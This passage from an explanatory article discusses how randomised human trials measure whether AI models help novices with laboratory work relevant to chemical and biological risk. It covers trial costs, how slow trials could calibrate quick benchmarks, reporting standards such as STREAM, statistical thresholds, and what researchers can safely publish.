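To illustrate the last row, suppose 30% of both groups finished. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −13 to +13 percentage points, which would rule out a 20-point gain but not a 10-point one.

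The trial would show how much models help with the ordinary skills that any chemistry project needs, which nobody has measured. A large gain would not show that generalists could make a weapon, because the trial leaves out controlled materials, dangerous products and the need to hide the work, and a student preparation has better published instructions than most specialist work. A second trial could use a less familiar preparation, where a model has fewer published instructions to repeat.

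### Using slow trials to check fast tests

According to METR's post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so the total would grow more slowly than the number of participants or models.

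A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for such a trial. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every release. The trials would show how scores on the quick tests relate to what real people can do with a model's help. If beginners did much better than in the previous trial, and the newer models had also scored much higher on some benchmark, developers could take the next rise in that score more seriously.

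With two trials a year, it would take two years to collect four comparisons, and the models would have changed a lot by then. Testing weak and strong models in the same trial would provide comparisons faster. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which researchers use large trials to find the exact points where models help or mislead people, then turn those points into automated tests. A good test would pair a photograph of a faulty batch with a beginner's vague question.

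Righetti acknowledges a limit to the proposal. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, the evidence therefore has to come before release.

### Standards for reporting

Even a good trial is of little use if readers can't tell how it was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, written after consulting 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society. Under this standard, developers should state which threat a test concerns, how they scored it, which safeguards were on, how people performed and what result would have changed their conclusion. They should also disclose how long they had to interpret the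 results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

STREAM mainly covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on human trials. Its criteria also cover how a test is reported rather than how well it is designed, so a badly designed test could score well if it were fully described. Still, using STREAM would make weak claims easier to spot. Gupta and colleagues write that no model report had fully met its criteria.

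The May 2026 guidelines for randomised trials fill much of the gap with 33 recommendations. These include registering plans in advance, measuring participants' skills before assigning groups, tracking who actually uses AI, and not telling graders which group each participant was in. The Active Site trial followed many of these recommendations, but its baseline surveys came in the fifth session, when participants already knew whether they had access to a model.

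The guidelines also set a stricter standard of evidence for new claims, a P value below 0.005 instead of the 0.05 most researchers accept. With a two-sided test, the chemistry trial above would then need about 190 people per group, nearly twice as many as before. This would prevent some false findings of uplift, but it could also delay the detection of real uplift. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out uplift wouldn't need to wait for a result that meets either standard.

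Their most useful suggestion may be a template for stating results that includes the people, task, comparison and period. In that form, Active Site's main result is that access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed 153 beginners' completion of three laboratory tasks by −1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −10 to +7) over eight weeks, compared with internet access alone. A headline such as "AI doesn't help novices" omits nearly all of these details.

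The framework is new, and its developers say nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research. Small teams may struggle to meet all 33 recommendations.

### What researchers can publish

Openness is harder in a dangerous field because a full report can help an attacker. A list of the mistakes that ruined people's plans also shows an attacker what to avoid. Transcripts may show which questions produced good answers. Even explaining why a harmless task is a good proxy could reveal which skills a weapon requires. McCaslin and colleagues also mention attention hazards, where a report may alert people to a danger they hadn't considered.

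Much of what readers need carries little of this risk. Researchers can usually publish how they recruited people, the group sizes, the model versions, the hours and pay, the success rates with uncertainty intervals, and whether graders knew which group each participant was in. They can hold back the dangerous task, the detailed marking scheme and the most useful transcripts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but that is better than relying on the developer alone.

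An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the Active Site trial and approved the paper. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that the AI companies set up. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design. Keeping funders off the board would avoid the question of whether they could hold back an unwelcome result.

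Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. If the unpublished trials are mainly those that found a lot of uplift, the published evidence will understate it. A public register could at least record that a trial took place, how many people took part and who holds the results, without describing the task.

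A trial with a harmless pigment avoids most of these problems. Researchers could publish the full marking scheme, other universities could repeat the trial, and an independent group could check the data. A small number of cleared specialists could separately judge how far skill with pigments carries over to making a weapon, which would be the sensitive part.
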